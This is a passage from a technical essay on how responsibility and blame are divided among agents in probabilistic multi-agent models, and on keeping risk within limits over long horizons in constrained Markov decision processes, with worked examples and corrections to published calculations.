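Braking is better only if 0.08λ is more than 1.92, so the weight λ must exceed 24. Mu and Najib set λ to 10, so the second car keeps going and the chance of a crash is 0.2. If λ were above 24, both cars would brake and the chance would fall to 0.12.

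The weight sets how heavily the second car is penalized for avoidable risk. When the first car brakes, the second car's degree of responsibility equals the risk it adds, so a weight of 24 has the same effect as raising its penalty for a crash from 1 to 25. A designer who wants the second car to brake has to include responsibility in its utility with a weight high enough for the penalty to outweigh the time saved.

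Mu and Najib print a different equilibrium, in which the first car brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625. The chance of a crash would then be about one half. They calculate this equilibrium from group values that do not match the definition. For instance, they let the value of the empty group vary with the cars' strategies, although it should always be 0.12. The resulting formulas give both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes, which contradicts the paper's earlier figures of 0.64 and 0.24. The expected payoffs in the example also do not follow from the stated rewards and crash probabilities. These errors do not affect the definition itself, but the printed equilibrium is not evidence of how responsibility-aware cars would behave.

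### How to compute an equilibrium

Both papers use a two-stage procedure. The first stage uses parametric model checking to express probabilities, payoffs and degrees of responsibility as formulas in the strategy parameters, and keeps only the strategy profiles that meet a stated requirement. The second stage searches these profiles for equilibria. If an agent randomises between actions in an equilibrium, those actions must all give it the same utility, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones, and this condition gives a set of equations.

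An equilibrium also requires that no unused action would do better. The displayed equations in both papers omit this condition, although it determines the equilibrium in the corrected junction example, where neither car randomises. An analyst who solved only the equations would miss that equilibrium.

In Mu and colleagues' version, an agent's overall responsibility is its active degree plus a chosen multiple of its passive degree, and its utility can be any polynomial in its responsibility and its reward. In the ball game, the first player earns 2 for catching and 1 for skipping, while the second earns 1 for catching and 2 for skipping. If the players want only to minimise their active degrees for a collision or a drop within two throws, then in the paper's solution the first player always catches and the second always skips. This is sensible because it prevents both collisions and drops,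 although the ratio is again 0/0.

The same pair of actions also earns both players the highest reward on every throw. Yet the paper calculates that players who care only about reward would skip with probabilities of about 0.78 and 2/3. Its calculation counts rewards only in sequences of events that include a collision or a drop, and even then the two probabilities do not solve the accompanying equations. If an agent counted all its rewards, reward and responsibility would not conflict here, so the example cannot show how the framework balances them.

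Both papers show that checking their logical formulas is in PSPACE, the same bound as for the earlier logic without responsibility. A program can calculate a Shapley degree by going through the groups one at a time, solving a Markov decision process for each, and keeping only a running total. This saves memory but not time, since the number of groups doubles with each additional agent.

The papers also state that computing an equilibrium is in PSPACE, relying on a known method for deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. In the longer version of their paper, Mu and colleagues justify this by treating each equation as having one unknown per agent and a degree no higher than the number of agents. This holds for a single move at the junction. But the formula for two throws of the ball contains x₁²x₂², which has degree four with only two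 agents, so the proof as written does not cover the general case.

Mu and Najib argue that, when the outcome is reaching or avoiding certain states, each agent's utility is linear in its own strategy, so it is enough to compare single actions. This can fail when a state is visited more than once. A player who skips with probability x on each of two throws skips both times with probability x², so the utility need not be linear in x, and randomising can sometimes be better than any single action. There may also be no equilibrium that meets the requirement. Mu and colleagues suggest that a designer could then introduce explicit norms or change the rewards.

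### Memory, information and coordination

Both frameworks assume that strategies are *memoryless*, meaning that an agent always chooses with the same probabilities in the same state. But both count outcomes over a fixed number of steps, and an agent often does better if it remembers how many steps are left.

Suppose a driver has two steps to cross a road. At each step, she can wait for a gap, which lets her cross safely with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves her where she is. She can also dash across, which succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a crash. The outcome to avoid is failing to cross safely within two steps. Her best strategy is to wait for a gap first and dash only if none comes, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

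A memoryless driver cannot do this, because both steps start from the same state. Her best strategy is to dash with probability 2/3 at each step, which succeeds with probability about 0.82. The unavoidable minimum probability of failure is therefore 0.18 if the model allows only memoryless strategies and 0.10 if she can remember the step. A driver who follows this memoryless strategy has a degree of responsibility of zero in the first case and 0.08 in the second, although she does the same thing in both. A modeller can avoid this discrepancy by making the step number part of the state, but a model that covers 100 steps may then have 100 times as many states.

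The frameworks also assume that every agent can see the current state. In heavy snow, a driver may not know whether another car is approaching. The unavoidable minimum is then too strict a standard for judging her, because it is the risk that drivers with a full view could achieve.

Agents may be unable to coordinate even when they can see the full state, but the calculation treats everyone outside a group as a single decision-maker who can arrange their actions perfectly. In matching pennies, where the outcome to avoid is a mismatch, the unavoidable minimum probability is zero because both players could choose heads. If each tosses a coin, a mismatch has probability 1/2 and each player has a degree of responsibility of 1/4. Yet if the players cannot agree on a side beforehand, neither can guarantee a lower chance of a mismatch.

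A player can nevertheless get rid of its share of responsibility. It follows from Mu and Najib's definition that if the first player always chooses heads while the second still tosses a coin, the first player's degree falls to zero and the second's rises to 1/2. Only the second player could now prevent a mismatch, by choosing heads. The first player's commitment lets the second match it, which is useful if the second knows about it, but the chance of a mismatch remains 1/2 until the second stops tossing the coin.

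## How is a rise in expected harm divided among those who contributed?

Mu and Najib compare the agents' strategies with the best that all the agents could have achieved together. An analyst may want a different comparison, such as a machine's performance before and after a refit. *Responsibility Attribution in Parameterized Markovian Models* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) presents a method that allows any baseline. The method takes a parametric Markov chain and two settings of its parameters. If the probability of an outcome differs between the two settings, it divides the difference among the parameters.

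Suppose a machine causes harm only when two parts, A and B, fail in the same trial, and the parts fail independently. At first each part fails with probability 0.1, so the probability of harm is 0.01. After a refit, A fails with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2, so the probability of harm is 0.1. How much of the 0.09 rise is due to each part?

One could change the parts one at a time. If A changes first, it adds 0.04 and B then adds 0.05. If B changes first, it adds 0.01 and A then adds 0.08. Banks face the same problem when they explain why two runs of a loss forecast differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that replacing the inputs in a fixed order accounts for the whole gap, but that each input's share depends on the order. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence and gives A a share of 0.06 and B 0.03. This method is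 the *Shapley-Shubik attribution*, which applies the Shapley value to parameters that each change in a single jump.

The *Aumann-Shapley attribution* instead moves all the parameters together, in tiny steps, along a straight line from the old setting to the new one. At every step it credits each parameter with the effect of its own small change. If f is the chance of harm and A's failure probability moves from x to x′, A's share is

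(x′ − x) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x dα,

where α is the fraction of the way along the line. Here ∂f/∂x is simply B's failure probability, which averages 0.15 along the line, so A's share is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. B's share is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The two attributions agree in this case, but they often differ slightly.

### What a fair division must satisfy

Baier and colleagues require six properties of any attribution. Two of them, efficiency and the null-player property, also hold for Mu and Najib's degree of responsibility. The other four are:

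- *Symmetry*: the shares do not depend on how the parameters are named or numbered.
- *Linearity*: if one quantity is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Non-negativity*: a parameter that goes up gets no negative share if raising it can never lower the quantity.
- *Affine scale invariance*: changing a parameter's units or zero point leaves the shares alone.

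Both attributions have all six properties, so the axioms do not determine which one to use. Each follows one or more paths from the old setting to the new one. Not every method of this kind satisfies the axioms, although Baier and colleagues state that all of them do. Changing the parameters in a fixed order also follows a path, but it breaks symmetry, since A's share is 0.04 or 0.08 depending on which part the analyst lists first.

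One suggestion is to choose paths that match how the change could happen. Aumann-Shapley uses a straight line, which assumes that all the parameters can move at once, while Shapley-Shubik assumes that each can complete its change in one step. Shapley-Shubik fits better if a workshop can only replace whole parts, and Aumann-Shapley fits better if the parts wear out together over several years.

### Why a threshold needs number theory

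An exact Aumann-Shapley share can contain logarithms. Baier and colleagues give the example of Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao's procedure for simulating a die roll with coin tosses. With fair coins, the chance of rolling a 1 is 1/6. When one coin's bias moves from 1/2 to 3/4 and another's from 1/2 to 1/4, the chance falls to 3/28. The Aumann-Shapley shares of this change are +0.0583 for the first coin and −0.1178 for the second. The Shapley-Shubik shares are +0.0595 and −0.1190.

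The first coin's exact share is 2 ln(7/6) − 1/4, found by working out the integral by hand. The logarithm appears because some tosses send the procedure back to an earlier state, which makes the chance of a 1 a ratio of polynomials. The two-part machine has no such loop, so its shares are ordinary fractions.

Suppose a rule depends on whether a share is at least some fraction r. A computer can calculate the share to more and more digits until it is clearly above or below r, but if the share were exactly r, the calculation would never end. Baier and colleagues solve this with a theorem by the number theorist Alan Baker. The theorem gives a minimum distance from zero for any nonzero expression made of logarithms like this one. This determines how many digits the computer needs, so the question is always decidable.

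The known bounds give an exponential-time algorithm, and nobody has shown whether a much faster one exists. Baier and colleagues expect ordinary numerical approximation to be good enough in practice. The formula for f can be a bigger obstacle, since it needs 2ᵏ terms for some chains with *k* parameters and only *k* + 3 states.

### The same refit over a longer period

If the machine runs for many independent trials, the outcome may be harm in at least one of them. Its probability over *n* trials is 1 − (1 − xy)ⁿ, where x and y are the two failure probabilities. The Shapley-Shubik shares are then:

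| Trials | Chance of harm before | Chance of harm after | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.995 | 0.444 | 0.156 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 1.00000 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

These figures follow from the published definition but are not in the paper. A's share of the increase is two thirds for one trial, 74 per cent for 50 trials and half for 1,000, although the parts and the refit are the same in all three cases.

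The split changes because the probability cannot exceed 1. Over 50 trials, A's change alone raises the chance of harm to 0.923, which leaves little for B's change to add if it comes second. Over 1,000 trials, harm was almost certain before the refit, so there is little increase to divide. The Aumann-Shapley shares for 50 trials are about 0.431 and 0.169, so the horizon affects the split much more here than the choice between the two attributions does.

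An analyst can avoid this effect by counting the expected number of harmful trials instead. Because expectation is linear, the shares for 50 trials are 3 and 1.5, which is 50 times the shares for one trial, and A bears two thirds of the total however many trials there are. This method only makes sense if a second accident is as bad as the first.

### Using the shares before making a change

Baier and colleagues class their method as backward-looking because they attribute responsibility after observing a change in the parameters. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a survey of related work, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) explain that backward-looking notions tend to be useful for inspecting a failure and forward-looking ones for designing a system. But the formula doesn't require the change to have happened, so a designer can enter the current and proposed settings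 and calculate each part's share of the added risk before ordering any parts.

The shares do not measure how much harm the designer would avoid by dropping part of the proposal. Over 50 trials, keeping the old part A would lower the chance of harm by 0.359, which is less than A's share of 0.444. Keeping the old part B would lower it by 0.072, less than half of B's share. If she can afford only one good part, she should compare these reductions rather than the shares.

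An agent choosing a policy this way would need the whole chain, a baseline for itself, and the old and new behaviour of every other agent. The baseline is the weak point, because an agent that is just as reckless as it was at baseline has changed nothing and so gets a share of zero.

An agent's strategy also usually consists of several parameters, and Baier and colleagues propose adding up the parameters' shares to get the agent's share. They show that this works for Aumann-Shapley, where the sum equals the share of a single parameter that controls all of them. It can fail for Shapley-Shubik. Suppose harm occurs only if three parts all fail, their failure probabilities all rise from 0 to 1, and one agent controls two of them. Adding the shares makes that agent responsible for 2/3 of the harm, while treating its two parts as one makes it responsible for 1/2.

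### The shortfall from the best joint policy

The best result the agents could achieve together is a baseline that no agent can influence. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses this baseline in a *multi-agent Markov decision process*, where several agents act at once and share a single reward. The paper measures a *policy*, or strategy, by its expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for slightly less. The amount to divide is the *shortfall*, the expected return of the best joint policy minus that of the agents' actual joint policy.

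Triantafyllou (2023), in *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, classes this method as forward-looking because an expected return averages over all possible outcomes. In his example, agents that each control one traffic light share responsibility for the increase in drivers' expected waiting time.

To divide the shortfall, Triantafyllou and colleagues first work out how much each group of agents could improve the return if everyone else kept to their policies. Suppose neither car brakes at the icy junction, and a crash has a reward of −1. The first car could reduce the chance of a crash by 0.8 on its own, the second by 0.4, and the two together by 0.88. The Shapley value of these improvements is 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second.

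These are exactly Mu and Najib's degrees of responsibility, and the two methods always agree when the return is minus the probability of harm. Mu and Najib start with everyone behaving as well as possible and hold agents to their actual strategies one by one, while Triantafyllou and colleagues start with the actual policies and let agents improve one by one. Reversing each order turns one calculation into the other, so whatever holds for the 2021 Shapley rule also holds for the 2026 degree.

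The Shapley value is one of five rules that they compare. *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could have improved. The *Banzhaf index* averages an agent's contributions as the Shapley value does, but gives every group equal weight. Their own rule, *average participation*, splits each group's possible improvement equally among its *pivotal* members, those who make a difference to at least one group, and then averages over all the groups. If neither car brakes, the definitions give these amounts of blame:

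| Rule | First car | Second car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0.48 to 0.80 | the rest | 0.88 |
| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Average participation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The shortfall is 0.88, so marginal contribution assigns more blame than there is to share. Max-efficient rationality does not settle the split and needs a tie-breaking rule. Average participation leaves part of the shortfall unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove which properties each rule has in general:

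| Rule | Total never exceeds the shortfall | Total equals the shortfall | No group blamed for more than it could improve | Equal blame for equal agents | Improvement never brings more blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Max-efficient rationality | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf index | No | No | No | Yes | No |
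| Average participation | Yes | Weaker form | No | Yes | Weaker form |

All five rules assign no blame to an agent that makes no difference to any group. The Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole shortfall, treats equal agents equally, and never lowers an agent's blame when its contribution to every group stays the same or grows.

### When doing better brings more blame

The property in the last column matters most to an agent choosing a policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues call it *performance monotonicity*. It requires that an agent's blame not rise when the agent switches to a policy with an equal or higher return and the other agents' policies stay the same. They prove that no rule can have this property while also dividing the whole shortfall, treating equal agents equally and assigning no blame to agents that make no difference.

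The proof needs only one small game. Their paper gives it only as numbers, but it can be pictured as two engineers looking after a pump. Each can do nothing, apply a quick patch or make a proper repair. If both do nothing, the return is 0. If at least one makes a proper repair and neither applies a patch, the return is 2. If either applies a patch, the return is 0.9, even if the other makes a proper repair, because the patch gets in the way of the repair.

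Suppose both engineers do nothing. Either engineer alone could have raised the return to 2, so they must be blamed equally, with 1 each. If the first engineer applies a patch instead, the return rises to 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1. But the second engineer can no longer improve anything, so she gets no blame and the first must take all 1.1, which is more than he got for doing nothing, even though he improved the result.

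Mu and Najib's degree has the same defect. We can convert the returns into chances of a breakdown, so that 0 becomes 1, 0.9 becomes 0.55 and 2 becomes 0. When the first engineer applies the patch, the chance of a breakdown falls from 1 to 0.55, but his degree of responsibility rises from 0.50 to 0.55. A cap of 0.5 on his degree would therefore allow him to do nothing but forbid him to apply the patch. This follows from the two papers' definitions, though neither paper points it out. At the icy junction, braking always lowers a car's degree, but a designer cannot rely on safer actions to lower it in other games.

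Average participation avoids the problem here because the first engineer's blame falls from 1 to 0.73. But it guarantees this only if the same agents are pivotal before and after the switch, and the patch makes the second engineer irrelevant. If the patch raised the return only to 0.1, the first engineer's blame would rise from 1 to 1.27. Of the five rules, only marginal contribution never penalises an improvement.

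### What the simulations found

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested whether rules for dividing blame reward good performance, using a grid of 64 cells. Two agents steer the same figure towards a goal worth 1, past cells that carry penalties between 0.01 and 0.5. The first agent sometimes misjudges these penalties. The second can override it for a penalty of 0.05, and plans its overrides using a model of the first agent that may be wrong. The second agent's policy is best for the team when this model is right, so under a rule that rewards good performance it should receive the least blame in that case. This held for marginal contribution and average participation, but not for the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index. Under those two rules, the second agent could lower its blame by planning with a wrong model of the first.

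A second experiment tested how the rules cope when agents have to cooperate. Four agents with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 choose at each step between an upper and a lower level. The team gets +1 if the weights on the lower level add up to a threshold and −1 if they do not. The thresholds were 1, 7, 9 and 10, so that at least one, two, three or four agents had to go down, but all four always stayed up. The paper plots the total blame without printing the values. Calculated from the weights and thresholds, as multiples of the shortfall, they are:

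| Rule | One agent needed | Two needed | Three needed | Four needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Marginal contribution assigns the team four times the full blame when any one agent could have fixed the problem, but no blame when the fix requires two agents. An agent guided by this measure could stay on the upper level forever without receiving any blame. Passive responsibility likewise assigns no blame to any of the three men in the example where they push a car off a cliff.

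Engineers face this problem when they debug AI agents built on language models. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) considers a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong, and tests each step by rerunning the agent from that point. Each step looks fully responsible if the other stays bad, and the two effects add up to about 2, but each looks harmless if the other is also rerun, and the effects add up to about 0. The Shapley value assigns one half to each step.

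### When nobody knows the agents' policies exactly

An investigator usually has to estimate the agents' policies from their past behaviour, and a wrong estimate can put blame on the wrong agent. If the first car at the junction never brakes and the second brakes half the time, the first car's Shapley blame is 0.56. It rises to 0.64 if the investigator wrongly believes that the second car never brakes, even though the first car's behaviour is the same.

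Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose *Blackstone consistency*, named after the English jurist who held that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. It requires that no agent get more blame than it would if the investigator knew every agent's policy. To ensure this, the investigator lists all the policies that fit the evidence and gives each agent the lowest blame it would receive under any of them. If she knows only that the second car brakes at most half the time, she assigns 0.56 to the first car and 0.12 to the second. If the second car in fact never brakes, the correct figures are 0.64 and 0.24.

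In the simulations, applying the Shapley value to a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the error in the estimate. The cautious version never gave an agent too much, but it assigned less blame in total as the uncertainty grew. Cautious average participation stayed closest to its full-information result, while marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the errors were small. With four agents, the ordinary Shapley calculation took about 2 seconds on a laptop and the cautious one took about 92 seconds.

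An agent planning ahead to keep its blame under a limit should instead calculate the highest blame it might get, because the lowest could fall under the limit even when the actual blame exceeds it. For the first car, the highest is 0.64 if it never brakes. The agent also needs a model of the environment, some idea of every other agent's policy, and the best achievable return for every group.

A method for dividing responsibility must also specify which actions count as acceptable alternatives. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a crash in which one driver ignores a stop sign and can then do nothing to avoid the collision, while the other would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method based only on results assigns more blame to the second driver, for obeying the speed limit. They present this as a common objection to judging by consequences alone. A designer could address the objection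 by removing illegal actions from the model.

Even with all this information, assigning blame by marginal contribution adds little, although it is the only rule that never discourages improvement. An agent's marginal contribution is zero exactly when its policy is the best response to what the others are doing. Minimising it is the same as maximising the team's return, which the agent could do without assigning blame.

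### Later versions

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the effect of a single action after a bad outcome. In a simulation, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI system's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of succeeding. About 46 per cent of that effect comes from how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterwards, and the rest from the patient's condition. If the clinician could not have foreseen the AI system's later responses, her blame falls to 73.5 per cent of the full amount. Across 8,728 such alternative actions, the sum of the two agents' separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95 per cent, while their Shapley shares always added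 up to it. An agent cannot use the calculation directly to choose a policy, because it starts from a recorded case and relies on assumptions about how chance events would otherwise have turned out.

Most Shapley calculations have been kept small by the number of groups they must consider, but the Aumann-Shapley integral does not need the groups. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to divide measures of online attention among 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. Earlier published work had stopped at about 1,000 agents. On one topic, the most-followed tenth of users accounted for 24 per cent of the total, but in a sample of 100 highly visible users, the same group seemed to account for 48 per cent. The calculation is fast because there is a simple formula to differentiate. The paper does not treat a large share as proof that a user caused anything, and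 its users do not choose policies.

Developers can also train agents on their shares. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes rewarding each member of a team of language-model agents with its Shapley share of the team's score. An agent trained this way may learn to avoid changes that would raise the team's score but lower its own share. Suppose one agent scores 1 alone, its partner scores 0 alone, and together they score 1. The first agent's share is then 1. If it specialises in teamwork, so that it scores 0 alone but the pair scores 1.2, its share drops to 0.6.

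## Can an agent keep its responsibility bounded over a long horizon?

Suppose a courier accepts a 1 per cent chance on each delivery of causing an accident for which she would be responsible. Over 100 deliveries, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Limiting the risk of each decision therefore does not keep the risk over the whole horizon within the same limit.

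Engineers who design controllers for vehicles make the same distinction. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, contrast *stage-wise* and *mission-wide* limits. A stage-wise limit applies to the chance of being in an unsafe state at any one step, while a mission-wide limit applies to the chance that anything goes wrong during the trip. They consider mission-wide limits more meaningful but harder to work with, because the calculation has to cover every course the trip could take.

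### Dividing a total among the steps

The simplest way to keep the total risk within a limit is to divide that limit among the steps. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the allowances for all the steps add up to 10 per cent, the total risk is therefore at most 10 per cent, even if accidents at different steps are connected. Divided equally over 100 deliveries, this allows the courier a 0.1 per cent risk on each. Wang and Gros show that an agent is safe over N steps with probability at least S if it is safe at each step with probability (N − 1)/N + S/N. This approaches 1 quickly as N grows, so on a long trip the agent can take almost no risk at any step.

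Adding up the risks of each step can greatly overstate the total risk. Suppose one courier in a hundred has faulty brakes and crashes on every delivery, while the others never crash. A courier picked at random has a 1 per cent risk of crashing on each delivery. Over 100 deliveries those risks add up to 100 per cent, but the chance that the courier crashes at least once is still 1 per cent. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) simulated a less extreme case, dividing a total risk allowance of 0.22 over four steps in three ways. The actual risk was close to 0.06 each time.

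*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that dividing an allowance equally among the steps gives the highest guaranteed chance of getting through all of them, but the advantage is small. If an agent divides an allowance of 0.1 equally over four steps, the guarantee is 0.975⁴, or about 0.904, compared with 0.9 if one step gets the whole allowance. The guarantee multiplies the steps' chances of success, so each step's chance of failure, given that all the earlier steps succeeded, must stay within its share. The paper adds that an agent may do better in practice by giving more of the allowance to the harder steps.

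### When there is no last step

If the agent works indefinitely, any fixed allowance per step eventually adds up to more than the limit. The allowances can shrink instead. For example, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent, 1.25 per cent and so on never add up to more than 10 per cent. But the agent can keep to them only if it has safer and safer options. If the courier's safest route carries a 1 per cent risk, she exceeds her allowance on the fourth delivery.

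In a model with finitely many states and actions, an agent can keep the total risk of harm below 100 per cent forever only if it has some chance of reaching, unharmed, a set of states in which it can be certain of avoiding harm. If no such set exists, harm remains possible from every state whatever the agent does. Because the model is finite, the chance of harm over some fixed number of steps never falls below a positive minimum, so harm eventually becomes certain.

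These states must also allow the agent to stay safe later. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop is still undamaged, but it can't avoid the crash. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) therefore describes *persistent* safety, which requires that the agent will always have at least one safe action available. The courier may have to stop delivering altogether to be persistently safe, just as the car at the dry junction could only be sure of avoiding responsibility for a collision by never moving.

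Many models avoid infinite totals by *discounting*, which makes each step count for slightly less than the one before. But a limit on discounted harm does not limit actual harm. If each step counts for 90 per cent of the previous one, a 1 per cent risk at every step for ever adds up to only 0.1, even though harm is certain to happen eventually. An agent that causes no harm for 50 steps and then causes harm at every step for ever has a discounted total of about 0.05. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, likewise point out that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on the long-run average.

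### The best strategy within a limit

An agent usually has a job to do as well as a limit to respect. A *constrained Markov decision process* has both a reward and a cost, with a limit on the expected total cost. The agent looks for a strategy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the limit. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 2021), a textbook first published in 1999, sets out the standard theory.

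If every accident has a cost of 1, the expected cost is the expected number of accidents. To limit the probability of at least one accident instead, a modeller can assign a cost only to the first accident.

Suppose the courier has four deliveries to make. On each, she can take a careful route with a 1 per cent risk of an accident, or a fast route that saves 10 minutes but has a 5 per cent risk. The expected number of accidents must not exceed 0.1. Taking the careful route every time gives an expected 0.04 accidents, and each switch to the fast route adds another 0.04, so the limit allows one and a half switches on average. Her best strategy is to take the fast route once and toss a coin to decide whether to take it a second time. This saves 15 minutes on average, while the best strategy without a coin saves 10.

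In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent can find its best strategy by working backwards from the last step. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains that this method fails when the agent must stay within a limit, because the best strategy may have to be random. The best action in one state also depends on how much risk the agent takes in others.

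The standard alternative is a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum under conditions that are also weighted sums. Its unknowns describe where the strategy leads. For each step h, state s and action a, q_h(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in s at step h and takes a. These numbers must satisfy four conditions, the first three of which appear in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020):

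- No q_h(s, a) is negative.
- At the first step, the values for each state add up to the probability of starting there.
- At every later step, the values for each state add up to the probability of arriving there, which is the sum of q_{h−1}(s′, a′) × P(s | s′, a′) over all previous states s′ and actions a′.
- The sum of q_h(s, a) × cost(s, a) is within the limit.

The program finds the values with the highest total reward. The agent turns them back into a strategy by taking action a in state s with probability q_h(s, a) divided by the sum of the values for all actions in s. For the courier, the values for the fast route add up to 1.5 over the four deliveries.

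If there is only one agent, the same program can limit Mu and Najib's degree of responsibility. The degree is then the probability of the outcome minus its unavoidable minimum, which is constant. If that minimum is 0.04, limiting the degree to 0.06 is the same as limiting the probability to 0.1. With several agents, the program does not apply directly, because the degree also depends on how well groups of other agents could respond to the agent's strategy.

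Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* also gives a linear program for strategies that randomise only once, at the start. The courier could toss her coin before the first delivery to decide between one fast delivery and two. Her expected number of accidents is 0.08 with one and 0.12 with two, so before the toss it is 0.1. But if the toss results in two, she knows from then on that her plan exceeds the limit.

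### The same limit, applied later

This conflict can arise even when the agent's strategy is deterministic. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a shortcut is open, and taking it carries a 20 per cent risk of an accident. If the courier plans to use the shortcut whenever it is open, her risk before the toss is 10 per cent, which meets a 10 per cent limit. If the shortcut opens, her risk rises to 20 per cent, which exceeds the limit.

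If the limit is meant to keep accidents down over many days, she can keep to her plan, because the days when the shortcut is closed offset those when it is open. If it is meant to protect whoever is on the road today, she should turn back.

Conversely, the original limit can forbid something that the same limit, applied later, would allow. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example, which *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses in detail. With probability 1/2, the system enters a region where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a region that pays 10 dollars per step and one that pays 20 but spends 10 per cent of its time in bad states. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5 per cent.

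Choosing the region with the higher reward would make the expected share 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 per cent, which is over the limit, so the agent has to plan to choose the other region. But if it gets to choose, it has already avoided the region it could not control, and the higher-reward region's 10 per cent is within the limit. Haviv saw this change in the optimal choice as a violation of *Bellman's principle*, which holds that an optimal strategy remains optimal from every state it reaches.

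Chong and colleagues show that a modified form of the principle still holds, in which the strategy remains optimal for whatever is left of the limit. In Haviv's example, the uncontrollable region uses up 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. The agent has a choice in half of the cases, so the remaining 2.5 points give a limit of 5 per cent in those cases.

The remaining allowance can also be too large to constrain the agent. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30 per cent of the time, on average, and has a 1 per cent chance of winning the lottery. If she does not win, she can limit her time broke to 20 per cent. The allowance left if she wins is then (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01, or 1,020 per cent, so she could squander everything and be broke for ever without exceeding the limit. An agent with a limit on its expected responsibility could be just as reckless in any situation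 that was unlikely enough beforehand.

Haviv proposed applying the limit to every course of events instead of the average. This stops the lottery winner from squandering her money, but no strategy can satisfy the limit in his example, because the uncontrollable region breaks it whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggested limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. The limit then excludes the uncontrollable region, and the agent may choose the higher-reward one both beforehand and when it gets there.

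Mu and Najib's degree is similar in that it leaves out the unavoidable minimum, but it does not remove the conflict. The courier could avoid the shortcut, so her degree for planning to use it is 0.1 before the toss and 0.2 once the shortcut opens. Best-effort strategies avoid the conflict but do not limit the probability of harm.

### Carrying the allowance forward

An agent that applies the full limit again at every step can exceed it many times over. Suppose the courier's plan for the rest of the day may never carry more than a 10 per cent risk of an accident. She takes a 10 per cent risk on the first delivery and plans to take none afterwards. If she arrives safely, the rule lets her make the same plan for the second delivery. If she does this for ten deliveries, her chance of having an accident is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

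Wang and Gros prevent this with a rule for changing plans. Any new plan must be at least as safe from the current state onwards as the rest of the old plan. The agent always has a permitted plan, because it can keep the old one. The chance of finishing safely rises and falls with events, but it averages out to its initial value if trips that have already gone wrong count as zero. So the courier has a 20 per cent allowance if the shortcut opens and none if it stays closed.

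A designer can also let each new plan be slightly less safe, if the first plan is safer than required. Suppose the first plan is 95 per cent safe, and each of two later plans must keep at least 98 per cent of the remaining chance of safety. The whole trip is then safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.98², or about 0.91.

The agent can carry its remaining allowance as part of the state instead of comparing plans. Brahmanage and Kumar show that subtracting each cost as it occurs works if outcomes are deterministic. If outcomes are random, the agent can reach a state where even the safest action would exceed the remaining allowance.

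For example, suppose the courier's limit is 10 per cent and it snows on half of all days. In snow, her safest route carries a 16 per cent risk, and on other days she has a route with no risk. Before she sees the weather, her lowest achievable risk is 8 per cent, so the limit is feasible. If it snows, she has caused no accidents yet and still has her 10 per cent, but every route carries more risk than that.

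Brahmanage and Kumar's solution is *soft budget-tracking*. Leaving aside discounting, the new allowance is

V(s′) + δ − Q(s, a),

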